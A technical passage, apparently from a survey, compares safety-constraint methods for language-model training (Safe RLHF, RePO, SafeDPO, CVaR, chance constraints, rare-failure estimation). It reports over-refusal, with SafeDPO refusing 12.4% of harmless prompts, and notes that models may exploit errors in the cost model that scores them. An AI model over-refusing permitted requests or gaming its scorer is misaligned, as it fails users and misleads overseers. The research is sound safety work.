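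The inequality also limits how many prompts can have a high rate of harm. A prompt's rate of harm is never negative, so it can replace φ, with the average taken over prompts. If the overall rate is at most 1%, then at most 2% of prompts can draw harmful replies half the time or more. A service that receives a million prompts a day could still get 20,000 such prompts without exceeding the 1% limit.

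Negative costs remove the guarantee. Suppose 99% of replies have a cost of 0.1, just on the unsafe side of zero, and 1% have a cost of −10. The average is −0.001, so the model meets a limit of zero with 99% of its replies unsafe. If no cost can be lower than −m, adding m to every cost gives a weaker inequality:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ (E[C] + m) / (t + m)

In the example with costs of −10 and +5, m is 10 and the average is −2.5. At most 7.5/15, or one half, of replies can cost 5 or more, and exactly half do in the example.

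Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write that limiting expected cost does not guarantee anything about worst-case or tail outcomes, and they constrain the whole distribution of costs instead. Their claim is correct for learned costs with no known minimum. It is too strong for non-negative costs, because Markov's inequality limits the probability of high costs, though often too loosely to be useful.

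A limit on the average is equivalent to the same limit on every output when the limit is the lowest value the feature can take, as in a total ban. The two are also equivalent when the limit applies to each prompt separately and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, since the average then covers only one reply. Some systems come close to this by always choosing the most probable token.

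### How Safe RLHF came to constrain an average

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, began with the stricter kind of rule. They wanted the most helpful model for which

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every reply y

They then replaced this with a limit on the average cost:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost because guaranteeing the safety of every possible reply is difficult with reinforcement learning, while an average cost has the same form as the average reward that the algorithm already maximizes. Training can estimate both from the same batch of sampled replies. Strictly, d controls only the average cost, which can fall without any change in the probability of harmful replies, although Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control that probability.

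Their way of learning the cost makes compensation possible. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They also ranked replies to the same prompt by harmlessness, and the cost model learned from both the labels and the rankings. The labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the rankings spread replies out on each side of it, so some safe replies get much lower costs than others.

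During training, the algorithm raises λ when the recent average cost is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and lowers it when the average is below the limit, so that helpfulness counts for more. The same λ applies to every prompt, so once the average is low enough, the penalty for harm shrinks even on prompts that still draw harmful replies.

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF three times in succession to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model derived from Meta's LLaMA. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. A constraint on the average can therefore accompany a large reduction in individual harmful outputs. The training prompts may explain some of the reduction, because from the second round onwards the researchers attacked the model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.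 They also compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either safety or helpfulness but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF.

Constraining the average became the usual approach. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still formulates the problem this way, with a KL penalty in the objective, although it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off during generation.

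### RePO removes the credit for very safe replies

Peng and colleagues distinguish two properties. A model is "expected safe" if its average cost is at most zero, and "critically safe" if every reply costs at most zero. To aim for the stricter property, they replace the cost with a rectified cost:

C⁺(x, y) = max(C(x, y), 0)

Rectification changes a cost of −10 to 0 and leaves a cost of +5 unchanged. The average for the two replies is then 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the violation shows up in the average. A rectified cost is never negative, so its average is zero exactly when the model is critically safe. A per-output rule can therefore be written as a constraint that the average rectified cost be zero, its lowest possible value.

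Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), splits each training batch by cost. Safe replies are judged only on helpfulness, so the model gains nothing by making them even safer. For unsafe replies, training weighs helpfulness against λ times the cost. λ never falls, because the average rectified cost cannot be negative. In their theory λ can grow without limit, which rules out every unsafe reply. In practice Peng and colleagues cap it. With a finite λ, the best model may still produce some unsafe replies if they are helpful enough.

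They first looked for compensation during training. They chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, close to and below zero, and trained on each set five times with different random seeds. On the set where the average was already below zero, nearly half of the replies were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer there, while RePO reduced unsafe replies. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch of 128 replies was still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with a few with RePO. This is the most direct evidence of compensation, because the model met the average limit from the start.

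They then tested finished models. The table includes SACPO, which trains on pairs of replies, first for helpfulness and then for safety. A reply counts as safe under the cost model if its cost is at most zero. The last column shows judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o of replies to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
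|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, initial | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
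| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama3.2-3B, a small Meta model, Safe RLHF reached a mean cost of −6.92, far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its replies were unsafe. SACPO did not meet the limit even on average, with a mean cost of 4.12 on the same model.

The table's comparison with Safe RLHF does not isolate the effect of rectification as well as Peng and colleagues suggest. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO's mean cost is also much lower, so Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have produced fewer unsafe replies too. Peng and colleagues also used a learning rate two and a half times higher for RePO. On Alpaca-7B the mean costs are much closer, at −12.50 and −13.85, and RePO still has fewer than half as many unsafe replies, 3.9% against 9.4%. But there they compared their model with one Dai and colleagues had already released, so other details of the training may differ.

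Both methods also trained on the cost model that later scored them, so either may have learned to exploit its errors. RePO still scores better when GPT-4o judges the replies, but far fewer replies are rated safe. The models are all small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and gave unsafe replies to more than half of the test prompts before safety training. Safe replies can offset harmful ones in the average at any model size, but it is not known how much harm this hides in a large model that rarely misbehaves.

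RePO also left 8.5% of the replies from Llama3.2-3B unsafe. Rectification corrects the training target, but training may not reach it. If training ends with the average rectified cost slightly above zero, users can still get harmful replies by retrying, and the remaining harm may be concentrated in a few prompts.

### Why designers still use averages

Average constraints are much easier to compute with because each rule needs only one multiplier. This is the main defence of them, although it does not address any of the four failures. *BSO* (2026) describes a later method that finds the best multiplier in advance and uses it to build the pairs of replies it trains on. Per-output constraints do not have this advantage. Peng and colleagues point out that the usual theory of multipliers needs at least one model that satisfies the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition.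 No model can do so when the limit is the lowest possible value, which is why a total ban pushes λ to infinity.

The case for constraining only the average has also become weaker since 2023. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original per-response rule and shows that its optimum has a simple formula, the RLHF optimum with a reward of minus infinity for every unsafe reply, which gives those replies zero probability. It trains with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair without a separate reward model. If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps their labels. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. The method needs no cost model or multiplier.

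In tests by Kim and colleagues, the stricter method, SafeDPO, was safer than Safe RLHF but refused more harmless prompts. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts, SafeDPO gave no harmful replies to the unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave harmful replies to 15.5% of them. But SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Some of these harmless prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict rule, but the rule still allows safe answers to harmless questions at the optimum. A more likely cause is that training spread refusals too widely. The safety gap also depends on the prompts. When people rated replies to 100 questions from another dataset, the two methods' safety scores were nearly equal, at 0.943 and 0.932.

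Designers can also keep the constraint on the average and add a safety margin. Dai and colleagues required an average cost of at most 0 in their first round and at most −3 in the next two. A margin usually reduces harm, but with signed costs a model can meet it by making safe replies safer. The replies with costs of −10 and +5 fail a limit of −3, but they would pass if the safe reply's cost fell to −12. In the four-reply example with signed costs, projecting onto a limit of −3 cuts harmful replies only from 10% to 6.5% and raises refusals from 20% to 28%.

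*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a different kind of margin to give a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model's expected cost is within the limit. The guarantee is useful when the designer has only a sample of replies, but all four failures can occur even when the expected cost is known to be within the limit.

Constraining an average is most defensible when the feature is yes/no and the bound is tight. A yes/no feature rules out compensation completely. If the bound is lowered a hundredfold and the rate of harmful outputs on a user's prompt falls by the same factor, the user needs about a hundred times as many attempts to get one. By Markov's inequality, lowering the bound a hundredfold also makes the maximum possible share of prompts with a high rate of harmful outputs a hundred times smaller. A tighter bound does not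 change the ratio of mild to severe harm, so severe harm needs its own feature with a much lower bound.

A yes/no cost may be a poorer training signal than a graded one. When Dai and colleagues trained on the output of a plain safety classifier instead of their cost model, harmlessness improved much less. A designer could train on the graded cost and still define the limit by a yes/no feature.

| Failure | Tractable duality | Safety margin | Yes/no cost with a tight bound |
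|---|---|---|---|
| Users retry | No answer | Helps if the rate of harm falls | Makes success take longer |
| Mild and severe harm fall together | No answer | Does not target severe harm | Needs a separate bound for severe harm |
| Safe replies offset unsafe ones | No answer | Helps, but safer replies can use up the margin | Solves it |
| Harm concentrates in a few prompts | No answer | Helps if the rate of harm falls | Limits how many prompts can be very bad |

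A very tight bound changes the model almost as much as a ban does. In the four-reply example, limiting harmful replies to 0.01% moves the distribution 0.1046 nats from the base model, compared with 0.1054 for a total ban. The remaining reason to use the bound instead of a ban is that a finite λ is easier to train towards. For severe harm, the designer can train with the tight bound and then filter the output, as GUARD does.

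## Constraints aimed at the worst outputs instead of the average

A low average cost can come from many mild violations or from a few severe ones. Three kinds of constraint can distinguish these cases better than a limit on the average. A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, limits the mean cost of the worst outputs. A stochastic dominance constraint compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model.

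### Three limits on the same chatbot

With the 1% limit on harm applied, the chatbot in the four-reply example gives mildly harmful replies 0.8% of the time and severely harmful ones 0.2% of the time. Suppose a mildly harmful reply has a harm score of 1, a severely harmful one has a score of 10 and any other has a score of 0. The mean harm score C is then 0.008 × 1 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.028.

A chance constraint has the form

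P(C > t) ≤ α

With t = 0 and α = 0.01, this constraint is the 1% limit, so the projection formula applies unchanged. The constraint does not account for severity, because any cost above t counts as one violation.

CVaR takes the average cost of the worst fraction α of outputs. With α = 1%, the worst replies are exactly the harmful ones, and their average cost is 0.028/0.01 = 2.8. This figure changes with severity:

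| | Harmful replies | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model after the 1% limit | 1% | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 1% harm, all mild | 1% | 0.010 | 1 |
| 1% harm, all severe | 1% | 0.100 | 10 |
| Projection onto a tail limit of 2.8 | 8.3% | 0.101 | 2.8 |

The first three models all satisfy the chance constraint. The last row is the distribution nearest to the base model whose worst 1% of replies have an average harm score of at most 2.8. It cuts severe harm to 0.2% but leaves mild harm at 8.1%, because the limit doesn't apply to mildly harmful replies outside the worst 1%. A designer who wants to limit both kinds of harm needs to combine this limit with the chance constraint.

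If harmless replies cost 0 and all the harm falls within the worst 1% of replies, the tail average is the mean divided by 0.01, so limiting one limits the other. The tail average adds information when more than 1% of replies are harmful. Two of the earlier models had a mean cost of 0.05. One produced mild harm in 4.9% of replies and severe harm in 0.009%, and its worst 1% average 1.1. The other produced only severe harm, in 0.5% of replies, and its worst 1% average 5.

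A tail average also stops very safe replies from offsetting unsafe ones. With the signed costs used earlier, the base model's mean is −1.9, which satisfies a limit of zero, but its worst 10% of replies average 8. The fraction has to be small, though. The worst 90% of replies include all the useful ones and some refusals, so they average −1, which also satisfies the limit.

Stochastic dominance requires, for every threshold t,

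P_π(C > t) ≤ P_ref(C > t)

If the base model is the reference, at most 10% of replies may be harmful and at most 2% severely harmful. A model with 2.5% severely harmful replies and no mildly harmful ones would fail the 2% limit, even though its mean harm score would be lower than the base model's (0.25 against 0.28). The base model passes, so the designer needs a safer reference or a required margin of improvement.

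None of these limits stops someone from retrying until a harmful reply appears.

### Projecting onto a tail average

Chance constraints and stochastic dominance limit averages of 0/1 features, so the distributions that satisfy them form a convex set with at most one projection. CVaR is different. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, write it as

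CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α }

For a fixed t, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture of two models can have a higher tail average than either model.

Suppose harmless replies score 0, mildly harmful replies score 1, and severely harmful replies score 10. If one model gives mildly harmful replies 2% of the time and another gives severely harmful replies 0.1% of the time, the worst 1% of replies average 1 for both. A system that picks one of the two models with equal probability for each reply gives mildly harmful replies 1% of the time and severely harmful replies 0.05% of the time, so its worst 1% average 1.45. Both models satisfy a limit of 1 on this average, but the mixture breaks it. The set of distributions that satisfy the limit is therefore not convex, and it may contain more than one distribution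 nearest to the base model.

The formula also suggests a way around this. A model satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ b exactly when some value of t gives

E[max(C − t, 0)] ≤ α(b − t)

For each t, this is an ordinary average constraint, so the designer can compute one projection per value of t and keep the one nearest the original distribution. With three possible costs and b = 2.8, the designer only needs to check t = 0 and t = 1. Setting t = 0 limits the mean cost to 0.028 and moves the distribution 0.045 nats. Setting t = 1 limits the probability of severe harm to 0.2% and moves the distribution 0.014 nats. The projection for t = 1 is nearer, so it is the one in the last row of the table.

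Risk analysts have used a similar technique. *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021) notes that KL-based methods can handle a constraint on a quantile, or on a quantile and a tail average together. Fixing the quantile amounts to fixing t.

### Limiting how many answers get worse

Fine-tuning a finished chatbot on new data can undo its safety training, especially if the data includes harmful examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to prevent this. They keep 5,000 prompts with safe answers and measure how much log probability each safe answer has lost since fine-tuning began. The constraint allows at most 5% of the answers to lose more than 0.1.

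They prove that a limit on the average loss can leave this share too high.

A count of violations has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a sloped function that is never smaller:

max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0)

The left side uses the settings from their main experiments, and the right side follows by arithmetic. Limiting the average of this function to 0.05 limits the average of max(Δ, 0) to 0.005. So the constraint they train on is still an average, but answers that gained probability can't offset answers that lost it. RePO's rectified cost works the same way. The constraint implies the 5% limit, but it would allow a single answer among the 5,000 to lose 25 nats, making it about 70 billion times less likely. They also describe an exponential version, which would restrict the largest losses much more if its slope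 were steep enough.

Training uses the ordinary fine-tuning step if it respects the constraint, and otherwise uses the closest step that does. This roughly doubles the time per step.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen-3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were classifying film reviews, classifying news and solving school mathematics problems, and half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. They compared it with seven other defences. These are results for the smallest model on mathematics, where the harmful share comes from a classifier's judgment of replies to 700 harmful prompts:

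| Defence | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| None | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, while AsFT and SafeLoRA keep updates close to a direction associated with safety. Only the chance constraint kept harm near its starting level while the model learned some mathematics, though the model missed most of the possible gain in accuracy.

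The method preserves whatever safety the model has at the start. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 78.6% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to between 77.6% and 79.4% afterwards. The method also didn't always keep the highest harm scores from rising. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 90th percentile of the harm scores rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, while SafeLoRA kept it between 0.76 and 0.78. None of the seven competing methods applies the same update rule to a plain average, so the comparison doesn't show how much the chance constraint contributed.

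The constraint also applies to fixed answers rather than to the replies the model generates, so a harmful answer can become more likely while a safe answer to the same prompt keeps its probability. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own replies as a next step.

### Training against the tail

Chittepu and colleagues sample replies from the new model and the reference model, sort each sample by cost, and compare the two quantile by quantile, the median with the median and the worst with the worst. Exact dominance would mean that the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile. They relax this and require an average improvement of at least 10 points across all quantiles, counting those where the new model is worse as zero.

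The relaxation weakens the guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so a fall of 10 points is certain only if nothing deteriorates. Suppose the reference model's replies cost −2 half the time and 2 the other half. A new model whose replies cost −22 and 3 equally often would meet the relaxed requirement, although its unsafe replies would be worse. The researchers report that the deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training.

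Their method can also weight the quantiles. If all the weight is on the worst ones, the constraint applies to CVaR, and making safe replies safer does not help satisfy it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. They used a cost model to measure the share of safe replies. In a separate test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two replies or declared a tie.

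| Training | Safe replies | Wins over Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Dominance, one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

With equal weights, the method did no better than Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from emphasizing the tail. The CVaR version gave safe replies most often, even though its average cost was about 12.5 points higher than Safe RLHF's. This is good evidence that the average can be a poor guide to safety. However, the cost model used to evaluate the replies was also used in training, and the advantage on HarmBench was small compared with the variation between runs. The reward model scored the CVaR version as somewhat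 less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the version with exponential weights as about equally helpful.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts CVaR in the objective instead of in a constraint. The method maximizes the average reward, less the KL penalty, of the worst fraction α of replies. It sets no bound b, so the designer still doesn't know in advance how bad the tail will be.

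An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, requires training a separate model for each α. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose the level of caution when using it. For each prompt and α, a second network predicts the reward threshold that separates the worst replies from the rest. Training then raises the rewards that fall below this threshold.

Their main tests use Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. On a safety task, the score is minus the harm cost, so higher is safer:

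| Training | Worst 20% of replies | Worst 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, separate model for each fraction | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst tenth of the replies made the worst replies much better than training on nearly all of them did, with no visible drawback. The adjustable model nearly matched the specialized ones. On a task of writing positive film reviews, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score of the worst 20% of reviews from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered that of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The spread between runs was about 0.25, so the drop is uncertain.

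Liu and colleagues say there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. The smallest fraction they trained on was 10%, which is far too large for rare harm. If one reply in 10,000 is severely harmful, such replies make up only a thousandth of the worst 10%, and most of the training effort goes to replies that are merely poor. A small α can also make a model too cautious for casual conversation or creative writing. A user could choose a large α to weaken the safeguards, so Liu and colleagues recommend restricting its range in high-stakes uses.

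### A bad prompt can still disappear

A tail measure can apply to all replies together or to each prompt's replies separately. Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs from all prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst replies to each prompt and average the results over prompts. Neither approach protects someone who sends a particularly bad prompt.

Suppose two models each give severely harmful replies 0.05% of the time. In the first, every prompt has this rate. In the second, one prompt in 1,000 gets a severely harmful reply half the time, and the others never do.

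| Average cost of worst 1% | Harm spread evenly | Harm concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| All replies pooled | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each prompt separately, then averaged | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Worst prompt | 0.5 | 10 |

The pooled measure is the same for both models. Averaging over prompts makes the concentrated model look fifty times safer, although it is far more dangerous for anyone who finds the bad prompt. This follows from the concavity Shapiro and Li describe, since the tail average of a mixture is never lower than the average of its parts' tail averages.

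A separate tail limit for each prompt would solve this, but checking it takes many samples, because 100 replies to one prompt include only one from the worst 1%. A compromise that is easier to check is a chance constraint over prompts, such as requiring that at most one prompt in 10,000 have a harmful-reply rate above 1%. This would catch the concentrated model, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining prompts can be. The constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab has the same limitation, because it limits the share of prompts whose safe answers become less likely, and each prompt has only one answer.

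### A penalty that stays fixed

Safe RLHF adjusts λ throughout training, which can make training unstable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix it and maximize

E[r] − λ · max(E[C] − b, 0)

The penalty is zero as long as the average cost is within the limit. The paper proves that a large enough λ keeps the best model's excess below any chosen ε. When rewards lie between 0 and R, a compliant model has no penalty and a reward of at least 0, so the best model's penalty can't exceed R. Its excess is therefore at most R/λ, and λ = R/ε is large enough. If rewards can be as low as −R, the same argument requires λ to be twice as large, a factor of two that the paper's theorem omits.

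For rewards up to 10 and an excess of at most 0.01, λ has to be 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ chosen by experiment, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained.

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method also limits only the average cost. They consider a limit on every reply too brittle to train on. RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging, but this penalty takes the average first, so costs of −10 and 5 would produce no penalty. Pandit and colleagues avoid such offsets by scoring replies with a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1.

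The classifier learned from 2,500 replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that ranking replies by harmlessness, as Safe RLHF does, can push a safe reply into the unsafe range just because the other replies were safer. In one example, a reply told a novelist to call a locksmith, and Safe RLHF's cost model marked it as unsafe.

People compared the two methods' replies to 1,172 prompts. They found the new method's reply less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. The new method's advantage in harmlessness over SACPO, which trains on pairs of replies, was much smaller, at 554 to 509. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, 106 of the new method's replies were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the classifier used to rate them had also guided the training.

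The new method improved safety without refusing more harmless requests. On XSTest, by human judgment, it correctly answered 225 of the 250 harmless prompts and refused 191 of the 200 unsafe ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues changed both the scorer and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The scorer's contribution is particularly uncertain because Dai and colleagues had found that a plain safety classifier worked worse than their cost model.

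### Why rare failures give little signal

Changing the constraint doesn't help if the model never fails during training. In standard reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and the algorithm adjusts their probabilities. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that training directly lowers a bad output's probability only when the model generates that output. Otherwise, the probability can fall only as a side effect of other changes.

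As training makes harmful replies rarer, fewer batches contain one, so further training becomes less effective. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) training has the same problem, because learning from the worst 1% of replies means discarding the other 99%.

Zhao and colleagues train a second model, the proposal, to produce poor outputs more often. It concentrates on failures that the main model is still relatively likely to produce, and it adapts as the main model improves. Training makes the main model less likely to produce these sampled failures, while ordinary reinforcement learning on its own outputs maintains the average reward.

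They first tested this on a small GPT-2 model that completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. With the proposal, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, and the average reward was nearly the same.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the method on two larger models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. It improved the trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad outputs, although for the smaller model the improvement appeared only where that rate was already low. An automated attack that adds hostile text to a prompt also seemed to succeed less often, but the test used only ten prompts. The trade-off was worse when they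 sampled from the main model instead of a trained proposal, so the proposal appears to matter.

Sampling from two models doubles the number of samples needed for each step. Zhao and colleagues compared methods using the same total number of samples, so theirs made half as many updates to the main model. Their method did well when training was nearly complete, but the methods with more updates did better when the main model still had much to learn.

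The method may also work less well where it is most needed, because a model that almost never fails at the start gives the proposal few failures to learn from. Nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale of frontier models. The proposal is also a model trained to produce bad outputs, so a developer would have to keep it secure.

### Noise, false alarms and the choice of limit

Tail averages are hard to measure even when the model is not being trained. A sample of 1,000 replies from the four-reply model after the 1% limit is applied contains two severely harmful replies on average. About one sample in seven contains none, and the estimated average for the worst 1% is then at most 1, well below the true 2.8. Another one in seven contains four or more, which gives an estimate of about 4.6 or higher. A training algorithm that adjusts λ from such estimates would alternately relax and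 tighten the constraint because of sampling noise.

These constraints also magnify errors in the scorer. Suppose a model is harmless, but the scorer wrongly gives one reply in 1,000 a cost of 10. The mean cost rises by only 0.01, while the average of the worst 1% rises by 1. Shapiro and Li prove that if costs have no upper limit, an arbitrarily small share of extreme values can raise a tail average by any amount, whereas a quantile barely changes. Some researchers count this sensitivity as an advantage because it means the tail average accounts for possible large losses. But with an imperfect scorer, it can push the model to avoid harmless replies that the scorer wrongly penalizes.

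A chance constraint with its own tight bound is more practical than CVaR for a severe harm that a scorer can recognize. It has a unique projection, false alarms affect it less, and the designer can read the bound as a failure rate. CVaR is more useful when severity varies continuously and there is no natural threshold, as with the size of a financial loss caused by bad advice.

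## Checking whether the rule holds

Suppose a designer limits severe harm to one reply in 10,000, trains the model, and finds no violation in 1,000 sampled replies. This is weak evidence that the rule holds. A model that gave severely harmful replies ten times as often as the limit allows would still pass this test 37% of the time.

### What a clean sample shows

If the violation rate is h, the probability that n independent outputs contain no violation is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

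h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials, where researchers often see no cases of the side effect that worries them. By this formula, 1,000 clean replies support only a rate below 0.3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the designer would need 47,000 replies. Even a model that breaks the rule at a tenth of the allowed rate has only a 74% chance of producing 30,000 replies without a violation.

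The bound also applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. A designer who wants the same assurance for each of 20 groups of prompts needs 30,000 clean replies from each group. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, the bound for each group becomes 6/n, so each group needs twice as many replies.

The outputs have to be independent, and replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Harm can be concentrated in a few prompts, as in the earlier model with one bad prompt in 1,000. A test with 100 replies to each of 300 random prompts also collects 30,000 replies but has a 74% chance of including none of that model's bad prompts.

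### Estimating a rate too low to sample

Most safety tests take one reply or a few per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful questions from five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions. Across 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

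Ten thousand samples per question is too many for routine use, so they turned to importance sampling. They altered a copy of each model to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the alteration. If s is the altered copy and π the model under test, the estimate from k samples is

h ≈ (1/k) Σ φ(y_j) · π(y_j)/s(y_j)

Suppose π gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 and s gives one 20% of the time, with the same relative probabilities among harmful replies. Each harmful sample from s then has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 samples from s will be harmful, so the estimate of π's harmful reply rate will be about (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If we drew the 500 samples from π instead, we would find no harmful replies 95% of the time.

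In practice, the weights are less even. If the copy seldom produces the kind of harm that π produces most, the estimate will usually be too low. The ideal copy is π conditioned on harm, the opposite of what a ban aims for. Angell and colleagues tried many versions of the copy, some blended with the original model, and chose the one closest to this ideal by KL divergence.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't confirm estimates of much lower rates, because even at 1 in 10,000 the reference sample contains only one harmful reply on average. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which the reference sample contained no harmful replies. One of their estimates for Microsoft's Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which a designer should treat only as evidence that the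 rate is very low. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

Other estimators have their own biases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often random inputs make a tiny model choose a particular token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and estimate exactly zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, tends to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance multiply to 1 in a billion. This method was often the most accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally. The overestimating method did better when underestimates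 counted far more, which matters for a limit on severe harm because overestimating is the safer error there.

### A test on held-out prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds the check into the training procedure, which it calls HC-RLHF. The developer sets aside some prompts and trains on the rest, using a stricter limit than the real one to leave room for sampling error. The trained model then answers the m held-out prompts, and the developer computes an upper bound on its average cost:

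average cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen error probability δ. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

The procedure has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. Among models that pass, the probability of being over the limit can be higher than δ. For example, if every model the developer trained were slightly over the limit, every model that passed would be over it too.

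The guarantee covers only the average cost. Suppose the limit is 0, and 4,000 held-out replies have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average is about −0.3, so the model passes. If the costs follow a bell curve, 48% of the replies are still over the limit.

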